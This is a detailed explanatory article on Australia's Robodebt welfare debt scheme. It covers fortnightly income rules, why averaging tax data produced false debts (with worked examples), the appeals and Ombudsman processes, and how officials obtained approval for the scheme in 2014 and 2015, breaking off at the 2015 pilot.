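# Australia's Robodebt scheme: automated welfare debts, failed review and mass repayment

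## Welfare payments, debts and appeals in Australia before 2015

Robodebt is the popular name of a debt-recovery programme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Officials compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared with the income on their tax records. Where a gap remained unexplained, staff (and later a computer system) spread the taxed income evenly across fortnights and billed people for the apparent overpayments. This had no proper legal basis. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a Federal Court class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. Researchers and officials study the programme as a failure of automated decision-making, and also because it lasted more than four years even though anyone who received such a bill could ask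 for a review, appeal to an independent tribunal or complain to a watchdog.

### Who ran the welfare system

Two federal departments shared responsibility for welfare payments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through Centrelink, the service that recipients dealt with, and its staff looked for overpayments and issued debts. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and legislation behind the payments, so a DHS proposal to count people's income in a new way also concerned DSS. Each department had its own minister and was headed by its own secretary, a public servant. In October 2014 the two secretaries signed an agreement on sharing information, managing risk and advising the government, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. DHS became Services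 Australia in 2019, and later documents use that name.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) passed DHS the wage figures that employers reported for each worker, but it had no part in deciding what anyone owed Centrelink. According to Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, the Royal Commission into Robodebt, which reported in 2023, saw a serious question over whether the ATO had disclosed the data lawfully, because an ATO officer could not judge the purpose of a disclosure without hearing from DHS how it would use the information.

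### A payment worked out every fortnight

People on income support told Centrelink every two weeks what they had earned, and their payment for that fortnight fell as their earnings rose. The Social Security Act 1991 based this calculation on income "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight.

Under the rates that Services Australia lists from 1 January 2013, a single adult looking for a job could earn $62 a fortnight without losing any of the payment. Each dollar between $62 and $250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above $250 reduced it by 60 cents. Someone who earned $450 from casual work in a fortnight would lose $94 on the middle band and $120 on the top one, or $214 altogether. If they earned nothing in the next fortnight, the payment went back to the full rate. Thresholds and rates differed for some other groups. Young job seekers could earn $143 before losing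 anything, students could earn more than that, and single people who were the main carer of a child lost 40 cents in the dollar across both bands. The rules also differed for people with partners, and some recipients had credits to set against their earnings.

Working in such short periods was meant to help people when they were short of money. According to the Royal Commission passages reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a person who earned little or nothing in a given fortnight would get support then, whatever they had earned at other times of the year.

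Annual income is therefore not enough to work out a person's entitlement. Two people might each earn $15,000 in a year, one in steady part-time work and the other in a single busy season, and be due quite different amounts from Centrelink. The tax system assesses income annually, so it does not need to know when in the year people earned it. The ATO's records normally gave one total per employer, and an employer could list the whole financial year as the dates of employment even if the person had worked for only part of it.

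### When an overpayment became a debt

The government can demand an overpayment back only if a statute makes it a debt. Older law required some failing by the recipient. Sutherland (2017) quotes section 246 of the Social Security Act 1947, which made an overpayment a debt if it resulted from a false statement or a failure to comply with the Act.

Section 1223(1) of the 1991 Act, the provision that Robodebt relied on, is much wider. According to the Department of Veterans' Affairs, it applies whenever a social security payment is made and the person who obtains the benefit of it "was not entitled for any reason". The amount becomes a debt to the Commonwealth as soon as the person receives the money. Shaw and Anagnos write in *Overpayments and debts* that most, if not all, such payments became recoverable from 1 October 1997, including those that a person received through no fault of their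 own. Services Australia applies the rule even to overpayments caused by its own computer or clerical errors, which it calls "no-fault" debts.

A recipient could not avoid a debt by showing that they had been honest. The department still had to establish that the person had received more than the law allowed, and by how much. Because entitlement was calculated fortnightly, it needed to know what the person had earned in particular fortnights. DHS instructed its staff: "Evidence is required to support the claim that a legally recoverable debt exists."

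Fault did matter for the ten per cent recovery fee, a penalty on top of the debt. An officer could add it if satisfied that the recipient had refused or failed to provide information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly not declared it, and had no reasonable excuse.

Once DHS had sent notice of a debt, it could deduct instalments from a current recipient's payments. It could also intercept a tax refund, take money from a bank account or sue.

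### Matching records, and choosing whom to investigate

Australia's welfare agencies, DHS and its predecessors, began matching their files against other departments' records in 1991. From 2004 they used "pay as you go" data, the figures that employers report to the ATO when they withhold tax from wages. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) gives the fullest account of the process. Glenn, then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the matching two years into Robodebt and was satisfied that it had not changed.

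Each financial year DHS compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with names, dates of birth and past addresses. The file left out tax file numbers, the ATO's personal identifiers, because the law restricted their use. DHS told Glenn that it sent the ATO about 80 million identities and got back about six million matches. DHS staff then discarded trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" after a company's name, and ignored discrepancies below a minimum size. This left about 300,000 likely overpayments a year. Each had a risk weighting based on how long the person had been on benefits that year and how far their declared earnings fell short of the ATO figure.

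DHS investigated only the roughly 20,000 of these with the highest risk, because it lacked the staff and money to examine the rest. An internal email of November 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, gives slightly different figures of 260,000 people matched for the 2013–14 year and capacity for about 30,000 reviews. On either count, DHS did not investigate around nine in ten matches. From 2010–11 it could store its matched data, so the unexamined cases began to accumulate.

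A mismatch was only a reason to investigate, and often had an innocent explanation. A recipient might have reported wages from "Maccas" when the ATO had the employer listed as McDonald's, so one job looked like two. Or the employer might have given the wrong dates. Under a separate statutory matching programme, the share of discrepancies that DHS dropped after contacting the recipient rose from about 17 per cent in 2007 to 25.5 per cent in 2010. Those percentages cover only cases that DHS had thought worth pursuing, so they do not show how many of the unreviewed low-risk cases would have produced no debt. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so reviews a year had probably already brought in most of the money there was to find.

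### What a compliance officer did

A DHS compliance officer checked each selected file to find out whether the discrepancy reflected a real overpayment. The officer began with the information Centrelink already held. A quick search of the business register or a conversation with the recipient could clear up confusion over an employer's name.

If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer asked the recipient for payslips or similar proof. This was a formal demand under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. Current recipients who ignored it could have their payments suspended or cancelled, while former recipients who ignored it faced up to 12 months in prison, unless they were unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse.

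Many people cannot find old payslips, and a recipient had no legal power to make an employer provide pay records. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office, describes how the officer then wrote to the employer and used DHS's legal powers to obtain payroll records showing the pay for each fortnight. If the employer had no records, the officer could try other third parties. The officer then typed the fortnightly amounts into a calculation tool called Multical, which worked out what the person should have received, and raised a debt if the person had received more.

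The officer could use averaging, which divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights, only when all of this had failed. DHS's instructions allowed it once staff had attempted "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information", and listed ways the result might be wrong, such as when a person had worked for only part of the year. According to the Royal Commission, recipients had often agreed that the averaged figure matched their actual earnings.

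The National Anti-Corruption Commission believed that averaging had apparently led to few overestimates before 2015, and to fewer complaints, if any. That may be right, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a person without payslips would struggle to notice that a debt was too high. In 2017 Glenn asked DHS whether it had modelled how often averaging overstated or understated debts, and DHS said it had not. The stronger argument for manual review is that an officer with the power to get payroll records had looked for the real figures first. But manual review was slow and expensive, which is why DHS completed so few reviews.

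### The ladder of appeals

A recipient who disagreed with a debt could appeal through several stages in a fixed order. Parliament set out the basic sequence in *Social Security (Review of Decisions)* (1988), and the later Administration Act kept it.

An appeal began with an internal review by an authorised review officer, a DHS employee with power to change the decision. The officer re-examined the case and wrote to the person with the outcome, the facts and the law or guidelines behind it. The tribunal could not take a case that had not been through this review.

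The next stage of appeal was an independent tribunal, which until mid-2015 was the separate Social Security Appeals Tribunal. AustLII's *Social security appeals process* notes that it became part of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) on 1 July 2015, and that its work passed to the AAT's Social Services and Child Support Division. Robodebt began at almost the same time. Lawyers call this first tier AAT1. A single member, who might be a lawyer, a doctor or a social worker, usually heard the case.

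The AAT carried out merits review, which meant that it looked at the evidence and made the decision again, rather than only checking whether DHS had followed the rules. It could affirm the debt, vary the amount, or set the decision aside and substitute its own. If a recipient produced payslips that DHS had never seen, the tribunal could use them. It could also find that DHS had not shown there was a debt.

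Either side could then seek a second review in the AAT's General Division, which, like the first tier, could affirm the decision, vary it or substitute its own. The tiers differed mainly in publicity. According to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), second-tier hearings were open and the AAT published its reasons online, whereas first-tier hearings were private. First-tier rulings were not routinely published either, so a person with an identical debt, or a lawyer advising them, could not easily learn that a tribunal member had already rejected the department's method.

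DHS knew about the AAT's decisions because it had been a party to the cases. But each decision settled only that case, so DHS could comply with it and still treat the next recipient as before. There was also no reliable way for tribunal rulings to reach the people in charge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that Services Australia create a system for identifying first-tier cases that raised significant legal questions and bringing them to senior officials in both departments. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

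A party could appeal from the AAT to the Federal Court under section 44 of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975, but only on a question of law. The court would not recalculate a person's earnings. Unlike the tribunal, however, it could give an authoritative ruling on what the Social Security Act allowed, which DHS would have to follow in every similar case. Murphy observed that if the government disagreed with the tribunal about averaging, it could have asked a court to settle the point. Recipients could also appeal, but they needed a tribunal decision first and usually a lawyer, and they risked being ordered to pay the other side's costs if they lost. Few people would accept that risk over a debt of two or three thousand dollars.

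This arrangement worked tolerably for individual mistakes. It was much less suited to an error in the method of calculating debts, because each recipient had to suspect an error and appeal, and a win at the lower levels removed only that one debt.

### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was the body best placed to examine a whole programme. The office takes complaints from the public about federal agencies, and it can also start an investigation on its own initiative, called an "own motion" investigation, into a problem that runs through many complaints. It can interview officials, read internal documents and publish its findings.

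The Ombudsman cannot cancel a debt or order a department to stop. It can only make recommendations, which agencies may accept or decline. Its investigations also depend a good deal on agencies' candour, since it is unlikely to ask for a document it does not know exists. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggest where the weaknesses lay. The Commission called for a statutory duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, and for a further power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's. It also recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any department under investigation.

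## Income averaging and the false debts it produced

Under Robodebt, DHS worked out what benefit a person would have received if they had earned their average income every fortnight, and billed them for anything Centrelink had paid above that. Compliance officers had once used averaging as a last resort, but DHS now used it whenever a recipient did not answer its letter or could not explain the discrepancy.

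Agreeing with the ATO's figure had the same effect. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), some people followed the letter's instructions and logged on to confirm their employer's name and their earnings, because the figure was their income for that financial year. Nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it.

### The calculation as a formula

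Suppose a person's full benefit is B dollars a fortnight. They can earn f dollars (the free area) without losing any of it, and each dollar above f reduces the payment by t dollars (the taper). If they earn y dollars in a fortnight, the reduction is:

R(y) = min(B, max(0, t(y − f)))

The "max" keeps the reduction at zero for someone who earns less than the free area. The "min" caps the reduction at B, since Centrelink cannot take away more than the whole benefit. The real rules used two tapers, and many people's payments involved other rules, but one taper is enough to show the error.

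Now let a be the average, which is the income on the employer's record divided by the number of fortnights that the record covers. For each fortnight on benefit, the person had reported some income r. The debt that DHS asserted was:

Debt = the sum, over all fortnights on benefit, of R(a) − R(r)

Replacing a in the formula with what the person actually earned in each fortnight gives the true overpayment. For someone who reported honestly, actual and reported income are the same, so the true debt is zero and any debt calculated using a is false.

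The examples below use the illustrative values B = $500, f = $100 and t = 0.5. With these values, the benefit starts to fall once a person earns more than $100 a fortnight and reaches zero at $1,100.

### Two false debts and a missed one

Someone might earn $2,600 in each of ten fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 16 fortnights of the financial year on benefit, earning nothing. Centrelink would pay them $8,000 for those 16 fortnights, and because they correctly reported no income for that time, they would owe nothing.

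The employer's record, however, shows $26,000 for the whole financial year, which averages $1,000 over each of the 26 fortnights. An income of $1,000 reduces the benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight, so DHS claims a debt of 16 × $450 = $7,200. That is nine-tenths of the benefit received by someone who had no other income at the time. If the job had paid $2,860 a fortnight, the average would have been $1,100 and DHS would have claimed all $8,000.

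Accurate dates would have prevented this by showing that all the wages were earned in ten fortnights before the benefit began. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year, and DHS no longer checked with them.

Averaging can produce a false debt even when the employment dates are accurate, if the person's hours vary. Suppose someone is on benefit all year, earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports all of it correctly. Centrelink pays them nothing in the fortnights they work, because $2,000 is well above the cut-off, and $500 in each of the others, for a total of $6,500. Averaging treats them as earning $1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle them to $50 each time, or $1,300 over the year. The asserted debt is the $5,200 difference, but the person owes nothing.

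The formula adds $450 to the debt for each fortnight without work. It subtracts only $50 for each fortnight with work, because the reduction for $1,000 is $50 less than the full $500 the person had already lost. The fortnights with work therefore offset very little of the error from those without.

Averaging could also miss real debts from undeclared earnings, which DHS built the scheme to catch. A person on benefit all year might earn $200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declare none of it. Their benefit should have been reduced by 0.5 × ($200 − $100) = $50 in each fortnight they worked, so they owe 13 × $50 = $650. But their average income is $100 a fortnight, exactly the free area, so the calculation shows no debt.

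### Why the errors went in both directions

Statistician Noel Cressie explains the pattern in the University of Wollongong's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land*. He uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem that compares a function's value at the average of its inputs with the average of its outputs. The two are equal if the function is a straight line, but if it bends they differ, and the direction of the bend determines which is larger.

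The benefit stays level until earnings exceed the free area, then falls to zero at the cut-off. If a person earns above the cut-off in some fortnights and below it in others, as with the worker who alternates between $2,000 and nothing, averaging understates their entitlement and produces a false debt. If their earnings are low, with some fortnights within the free area and some above it, averaging overstates their entitlement. It then misses a debt if the person hid those earnings, or produces a credit if they declared them. Had the person with $200 fortnights reported everything, the formula would have given minus $650, as if Centrelink owed them money.

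Cressie argues that a consistent system would have issued such credits, and that Robodebt did not. He speculates that a line of code may have excluded them. Without the credits, errors in the method could only cost people money.

### When an average is right

Averaging works when earnings are steady. If someone earns $500 every fortnight and declares only $300, their payment should fall by $200 a fortnight but falls by only $100, so they owe $2,600 over the year. Averaging gives the same debt because their average income matches their actual income in every fortnight.

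Averaging can also produce the right total for some uneven earnings. If a person on benefit all year earns $300 one fortnight and $700 the next, every extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by the same amount, so the larger reduction in one fortnight offsets the smaller reduction in the other.

DHS could not tell from an annual total whether a person had earned it steadily or irregularly. To know whether the average was safe to use, it needed the fortnightly earnings details that averaging was meant to save it from collecting.

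### Casual workers and students

Few people on benefits had the steady wages that the method required. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge that recipients' jobs were often casual, part-time or intermittent, and might not last the year. Someone with a full-time salary all year would rarely have qualified for unemployment benefits, so the people most likely to have both wages and a benefit in the same year were those moving in and out of work or picking up shifts when they could.

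Students faced a further problem because Australia's financial year runs from July to June, while courses usually start near the beginning of the calendar year. A person who leaves a job to study therefore has six months of wages and six months of student payments in one tax year. This happened to Deanna Amato, whose Federal Court challenge later led the government to concede that such debts were unlawful. In evidence to the Royal Commission quoted by Austaxpolicy, she said she had worked full-time for the first half of the year and claimed Austudy, a payment for older students, only in the second. DHS had averaged her wages over all twelve months. The mistake was "really obvious" to her because she knew when she had worked, which DHS had not found out.

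The best evidence on how common this was comes from the *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Whiteford, 2023). The Commission asked Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, whether anyone could reasonably treat averaging as a measure of fortnightly income, and whether its faults would have been visible in 2015.

Whiteford used DSS records of people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19: Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit), Youth Allowance, Austudy and two kinds of Parenting Payment. According to his summary in Austaxpolicy, people on these payments made up about 91 per cent of those whose discrepancies DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019. People on Newstart and Youth Allowance alone made up 75 per cent of those affected, and between 20 and 40 per cent of recipients of those two payments had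 earnings while on benefit.

Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income across the financial year. The share was below 3 per cent for youth payments, around 5 per cent for Newstart and Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for Parenting Payment. Among those with variable incomes, more than 90 per cent had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when the difference was over $200. For comparison, the free area for a single job seeker was $62 a fortnight in 2013.

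Many people also spent only part of the year on benefit, like the worker in the example who lost a job. In 2015–16 nearly 1.2 million people received Newstart at some point. About 500,000 joined it during the year and 325,000 left. Anyone who worked before joining or after leaving could have had wages in their annual total that they earned while off benefit.

These figures disprove the assumption that earnings were steady. They do not show how many debts were false, because income can vary without making the total debt wrong, as it does for the person who alternates between $300 and $700. Counting the false debts would require comparing each averaged result with the recipient's actual fortnightly pay.

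Cressie roughly estimates an error rate of around 80 per cent by dividing the 470,000 or so debts that the government conceded in 2020 by the about 567,000 raised through averaging. This is probably best read as the share of debts that the government gave up. It did so because the method had no legal basis, without first establishing what each person had earned, so some of the 470,000 debts may involve people who had been overpaid by some amount. Cressie also mentions a figure of at least 27 per cent, raised in Parliament in February 2023, but does not explain how it was calculated.

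His practical suggestion is more persuasive. DHS could have invented a set of realistic incomes for people who owed nothing, run them through the calculation and counted how many produced debts. This test needs no payslips, and DHS could have run it before sending the first letter.

### A penalty on the work that governments had encouraged

Whiteford also writes in Austaxpolicy that governments have amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual jobs. Two of the measures were the Working Credit, for unemployed people and some others, and the more generous Income Bank for students. Both let people build up credits in fortnights when they earned little and use them to keep more of their benefit when they earned more.

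These schemes encouraged students to study through the term and take extra shifts in the holidays, which would make their earnings very uneven. Averaging erases that pattern, including the fortnights with little or no work in which the credits built up, so nobody could work out from an averaged record what a student had been allowed to keep.

For this reason Whiteford calls averaging "completely inconsistent" with the policy of governments since the 1980s. If he is right, changing the law to permit averaging would not have solved the policy problem, because people who took irregular work would still have faced larger bills than people who earned the same amount steadily or did not work at all. He wrote about the danger of averaging in 2017, and remembers thinking at the time that Centrelink could not possibly have done it.

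### Why an average could not prove a debt

Before DHS could claim an overpayment, it legally had to establish that the person had received more than they were entitled to, and a crude estimate did not establish that. Officials use estimates for many purposes, and even crude ones are not always unlawful.

While DHS was still sending debt notices, Terry Carney, an emeritus professor at Sydney Law School, explained in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that section 1222A of the Act recognises a debt only where a provision creates one. No provision made a mismatch with tax data a debt, so DHS had to show an actual overpayment under section 1223.

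Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so DHS had to identify overpayments fortnight by fortnight. Carney compares averaging to working out how much rain fell in a particular fortnight by dividing the annual rainfall by 26. The answer is useless unless rain falls evenly throughout the year.

DHS also had to prove the debt. Carney relies on *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, a 1984 Full Federal Court decision, for the rule that there is no debt in law if the department does not produce enough material. He adds that, under the High Court's Briginshaw principle, a serious allegation calls for firmer proof than indirect inference. The case against averaging does not depend on that principle, because even the ordinary standard of proof required DHS to have some evidence about the fortnights in question.

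An unanswered letter gave DHS no information about a person's wages, which weakens any defence that it had asked the recipient, received no answer and used the best figure available. The system operated roughly that way, although Carney noted in 2018 that the government had never published its legal reasoning. A recipient who did not reply might have moved house, lost their payslips or not understood the question. DHS also already had a figure for each fortnight, which the recipient had reported at the time. Victoria Legal Aid, which acted in a test case against the scheme, argued in its submissions that the department had not properly weighed the client's own reports and had not asked her employer for records that it could have obtained.

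The tax data did not contradict those reports either. The worker who lost a job told Centrelink they had earned nothing in 16 fortnights, and the employer told the ATO it had paid them $26,000 that year. Both statements were true, and they conflicted only after DHS spread the $26,000 over fortnights in which the person had not worked.

The declaration that Murphy made in 2021, with the government's consent, puts the defect in precise terms. It applies to a decision that someone owed a debt under section 1223 if all of the following were true:

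- The person's rate of payment depended on their ordinary income each fortnight.
- The government assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It reached that assumption by averaging ATO data over a longer period, as if the person had earned at a constant rate.
- It relied solely on the ATO data, with no evidence that they were "likely to have earned employment income at a constant fortnightly rate" and nothing else to support the assumption.

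Such a decision "was not validly made". In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court set aside its approval of the 2021 settlement, but the order covered only the settlement terms and left this declaration in place.

The last condition matters most. The court did not ban averaging or the use of tax data. If an employer had confirmed that a person received the same wage every fortnight, the average would have had evidence to support it. The older practice was easier to defend because recipients often agreed that the averaged figure matched their real pay. Without such evidence, DHS was assuming that a person had earned the average amount each fortnight, which it had to prove.

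The government went slightly further in an admission it filed in the class action in July 2020. It accepted that a debt was invalid if the amount depended "wholly or in part" on unsupported averaging. A debt was therefore invalid even if the person had found payslips for half the year and DHS had averaged only the other half.

A person could still owe money even if the decision that raised their debt was invalid. A recipient who had hidden half their wages could also receive an averaged debt notice, and the government argued in the class action that it could keep money collected from people who really had been overpaid. But to identify those people, it would have had to find out what recipients had earned and when, which the scheme had not done.

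The same gap undermined the 10 per cent recovery fee, which required some fault by the recipient. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, later internal legal advice seems to have been based on the view that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". For the worker who lost a job, the fee would have added $720 to a false debt of $7,200, even though the worker's reports were correct.

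None of this required hindsight, since DSS's own lawyers had pointed to the fortnightly test in late 2014, before the scheme began.

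## 2014 to 2016: approval of the scheme and removal of staff checks

The idea for Robodebt came from DHS's Customer Compliance Branch, whose staff investigated overpayments and by 2014 were under growing pressure to review more cases. The Coalition government, elected in September 2013, had made debt reduction one of its main priorities, and officials generally saw welfare as a reliable source of savings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a chapter-by-chapter guide to the Royal Commission's findings, traces the proposal from the branch to Cabinet.

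In June 2014 the branch suggested using averaged tax data to work out what people should have received. Its officers believed the law already allowed this and cited section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, because the section permits averaging only in specific circumstances. The officers saw an obstacle in DHS's own policy, which allowed averaging in fewer cases than they needed. They suggested overcoming it by promoting the change as a way to reduce the regulatory burden on third parties such as employers, whose payroll records had let compliance officers check whether a debt was real.

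Two of the officers later said they saw no conflict with the fortnightly test because averaging produced a notional income for each fortnight and DHS had "always" used the method. Neither was a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that it was unlawful.

DHS had evidence that the method was inaccurate. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed. The comparison does not show how large the differences were, or whether averaging usually made debts too high or too low. But it would have been an obvious starting point for the modelling that DHS told Glenn in 2017 it had never done.

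### The lawyers' warning

DHS needed DSS's support, because DSS was responsible for the legislation. Officers from the two departments met several times in October 2014, without agendas or minutes. DSS disliked the proposal and asked its in-house lawyers about it. The lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging, or "smoothing", a year's income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS's policy staff gave similar advice and added that the amount of the debt might be wrong.

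The lawyers' use of "may" left some room for argument, but on 16 January 2015 a DSS official, Whitecross, emailed deputy secretary Serena Wilson and strongly advised against the proposal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Wilson later agreed in evidence that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". Finn Pratt, then DSS secretary, did not recall receiving it at the time. When he read it at the Royal Commission's hearings, he called it "excellent advice".

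DSS usually shared legal advice only if another department asked for it, because it wanted to protect legal privilege, the right to keep such advice confidential. The Royal Commission doubted that this was a sound reason. The privilege belonged to the Commonwealth as a whole, so one department could show advice to another without losing the privilege. The practice made it easier to leave the 2014 advice out of the papers that went to Cabinet.

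### The minute that Morrison signed

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014, and a week later he met Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS. In January he told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS had its own minister, Marise Payne, but Morrison asked for a brief on how to improve the integrity of welfare payments. In the brief, DHS included the proposal that became Robodebt, which it then called the "PAYG Clean Up".

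DSS sent DHS its objections to the draft on 20 January. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the work, passed them to two other DHS officers, Britton and Brown, with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Britton sent back a reply, drafted by a colleague, Ryman, that did not answer the legal point, as Withnell, Britton and Ryman all later accepted. By 23 January Withnell had rewritten the draft to remove every mention of "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and of the need for new legislation. After further comments from DSS, the final version did mention legislative change, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason for it.

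DHS submitted this document, known as the Executive Minute, on 12 February. In it, officials told the ministers that, according to DSS, the proposal might need a policy change and would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February. His signature authorised DHS to develop the proposal for the budget and to work with DSS on the policy and legislative changes, but did not approve a scheme of averaging under the existing law.

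### What Cabinet's committee approved

By 3 March, 11 days after Morrison signed the minute, DHS had prepared a New Policy Proposal, the document ministers use to seek approval for a budget measure. Unlike the minute, the proposal stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention legal risks or averaging, and it stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

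DSS received the proposal on 4 March. Morrison then took it to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending, as one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the committee approved it on 25 March, 33 days after Morrison had agreed to pursue a change in the law.

The Royal Commission thought that nobody closely involved could have believed the innocent explanation, that DHS had redesigned the scheme in those weeks to stop relying on averaging. Its overview, reproduced by the Tasmanian Times, noted that DHS still planned 866,857 reviews covering the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The expected gross savings had also barely changed, from $1.2 billion in the Executive Minute to $1.1 billion in the Cabinet proposal. DHS could hardly have completed the same number of reviews at a similar cost if it had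 gone back to collecting payroll records.

Changing the law would also have been difficult. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received their benefits, and the Royal Commission was sure that such a bill would have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. Pratt testified that choosing savings measures involved judging which ones the Senate would pass and whether the money was worth the "political pain". A measure that seemed to need no legislation avoided much of the likely opposition.

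The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell accepted that the document was apt to mislead, but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission found that Payne had been entitled to accept the assurance that nothing would change. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the submission was being prepared. It found that Campbell and Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

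DSS did not pursue the question either. The Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know in March 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging. But it thought she had avoided asking how the measure could work without averaging, because DHS resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

### The savings forecast

In the May 2015 budget, the government announced the measure that began Robodebt, which it called Employment Income Matching. The measure was to provide most of the $1.7 billion that the government expected to save over five years from a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". The package also brought federal police officers into a taskforce on welfare fraud. Ministers often mentioned the two measures together, even though overpayments could result from honest mistakes and the Royal Commission heard that fraud was a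 minuscule part of the welfare system.

The forecast savings of $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews averaged about $1,270 per review, including any reviews that found no debt. DHS would have needed about 43 years to complete them at the old rate of roughly 20,000 a year. The savings therefore depended on reducing the work staff did on each case.

The government later added more financial years to the scheme, first 2013–14 and 2014–15, then the three years to 2017–18. This raised the expected savings well above the original figure. The Attorney-General's Department puts the total budgeted savings at $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million, less than a tenth of that. The government spent about $971 million running, suspending and winding back the scheme, for a net loss of about $565 million.

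Some weaknesses in the forecast were visible from the start. DHS had already reviewed the most promising files for each of those years, and it had assumed that far more people would reply to its letters than did so in the 2015 trial. Some DHS officials doubted that the proposal was ready for Cabinet, but the Royal Commission found that their concerns were either not raised or not heard because of the pressure to "just get it done".

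### The defence that averaging was nothing new

Ministers and officials defended the scheme by arguing that DHS had long used averaging. Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice and a "foundational way" in which DHS worked. The Commission rejected this evidence as untrue.

It accepted that staff had averaged incomes before 2015, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information. Under Robodebt, DHS used the same arithmetic without that support. The defence was accurate about the calculation but left out the checks that had made the old practice safer.

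Campbell repeated the argument in January 2017, when she assured DHS staff that the department had not changed the way it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. In an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, disagreed, telling Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months". DHS had begun raising debts from tax data that neither the recipient nor the employer had confirmed in the middle of 2015, about 18 months earlier.

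Morrison also argued that the legal advice had changed. According to the Namoi Valley Independent, he said that DSS had revised its view on the need for legislation "by the time of the submission going to cabinet". A checklist in the Cabinet proposal gave this argument some support, as officials had answered no to the question "Is legislation required?"

The question could be read as asking only whether the government needed a new law to spend the money, but the Royal Commission accepted Morrison's evidence that the answer could also cover whether the measure itself was lawful. It still held that he could not simply rely on the answer, because it contradicted the minute he had signed the month before. The Commission found that he should have asked what had changed, and that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not making that obvious inquiry.

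Morrison (2023), in *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, rejected the findings against him as "disproportionate, wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear evidence". His strongest point is that his officials let him down, and the Royal Commission agreed that neither department had given him frank and full advice. The Commission attributed this failure partly to the pressure to deliver savings and to Morrison's own direction. His account also does not explain why he presented his colleagues with a proposal that denied the law had to change, when he knew DSS had said it did.

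In 2017 senior DSS officers gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman a different explanation, saying that after the 2014 advice DHS had changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data, which removed the need for legislation. The Royal Commission found that the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The opportunity would not have solved the legal problem either, because a recipient's silence was not evidence of what they had earned.

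It is harder to establish how clear this was to the ministers who approved the scheme. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia left the question partly open in 2026, writing that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017".

### The 2015 pilot and the first averaged debts

A month after the committee's approval, DHS sought policy advice about using averaging more widely. Emma Kate McGuirk, the director responsible for income test policy, supported the idea provided that recipients had the opportunity to declare their income correctly for each fortnight and that averaging remained the "last resort".

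That phrase later became a standard defence of the scheme, but its meaning had changed. Before 2015, compliance officers resorted to averaging after trying the recipient, the employer and other possible sources. Under the new process, DHS resorted to it once the recipient failed to provide an acceptable explanation.

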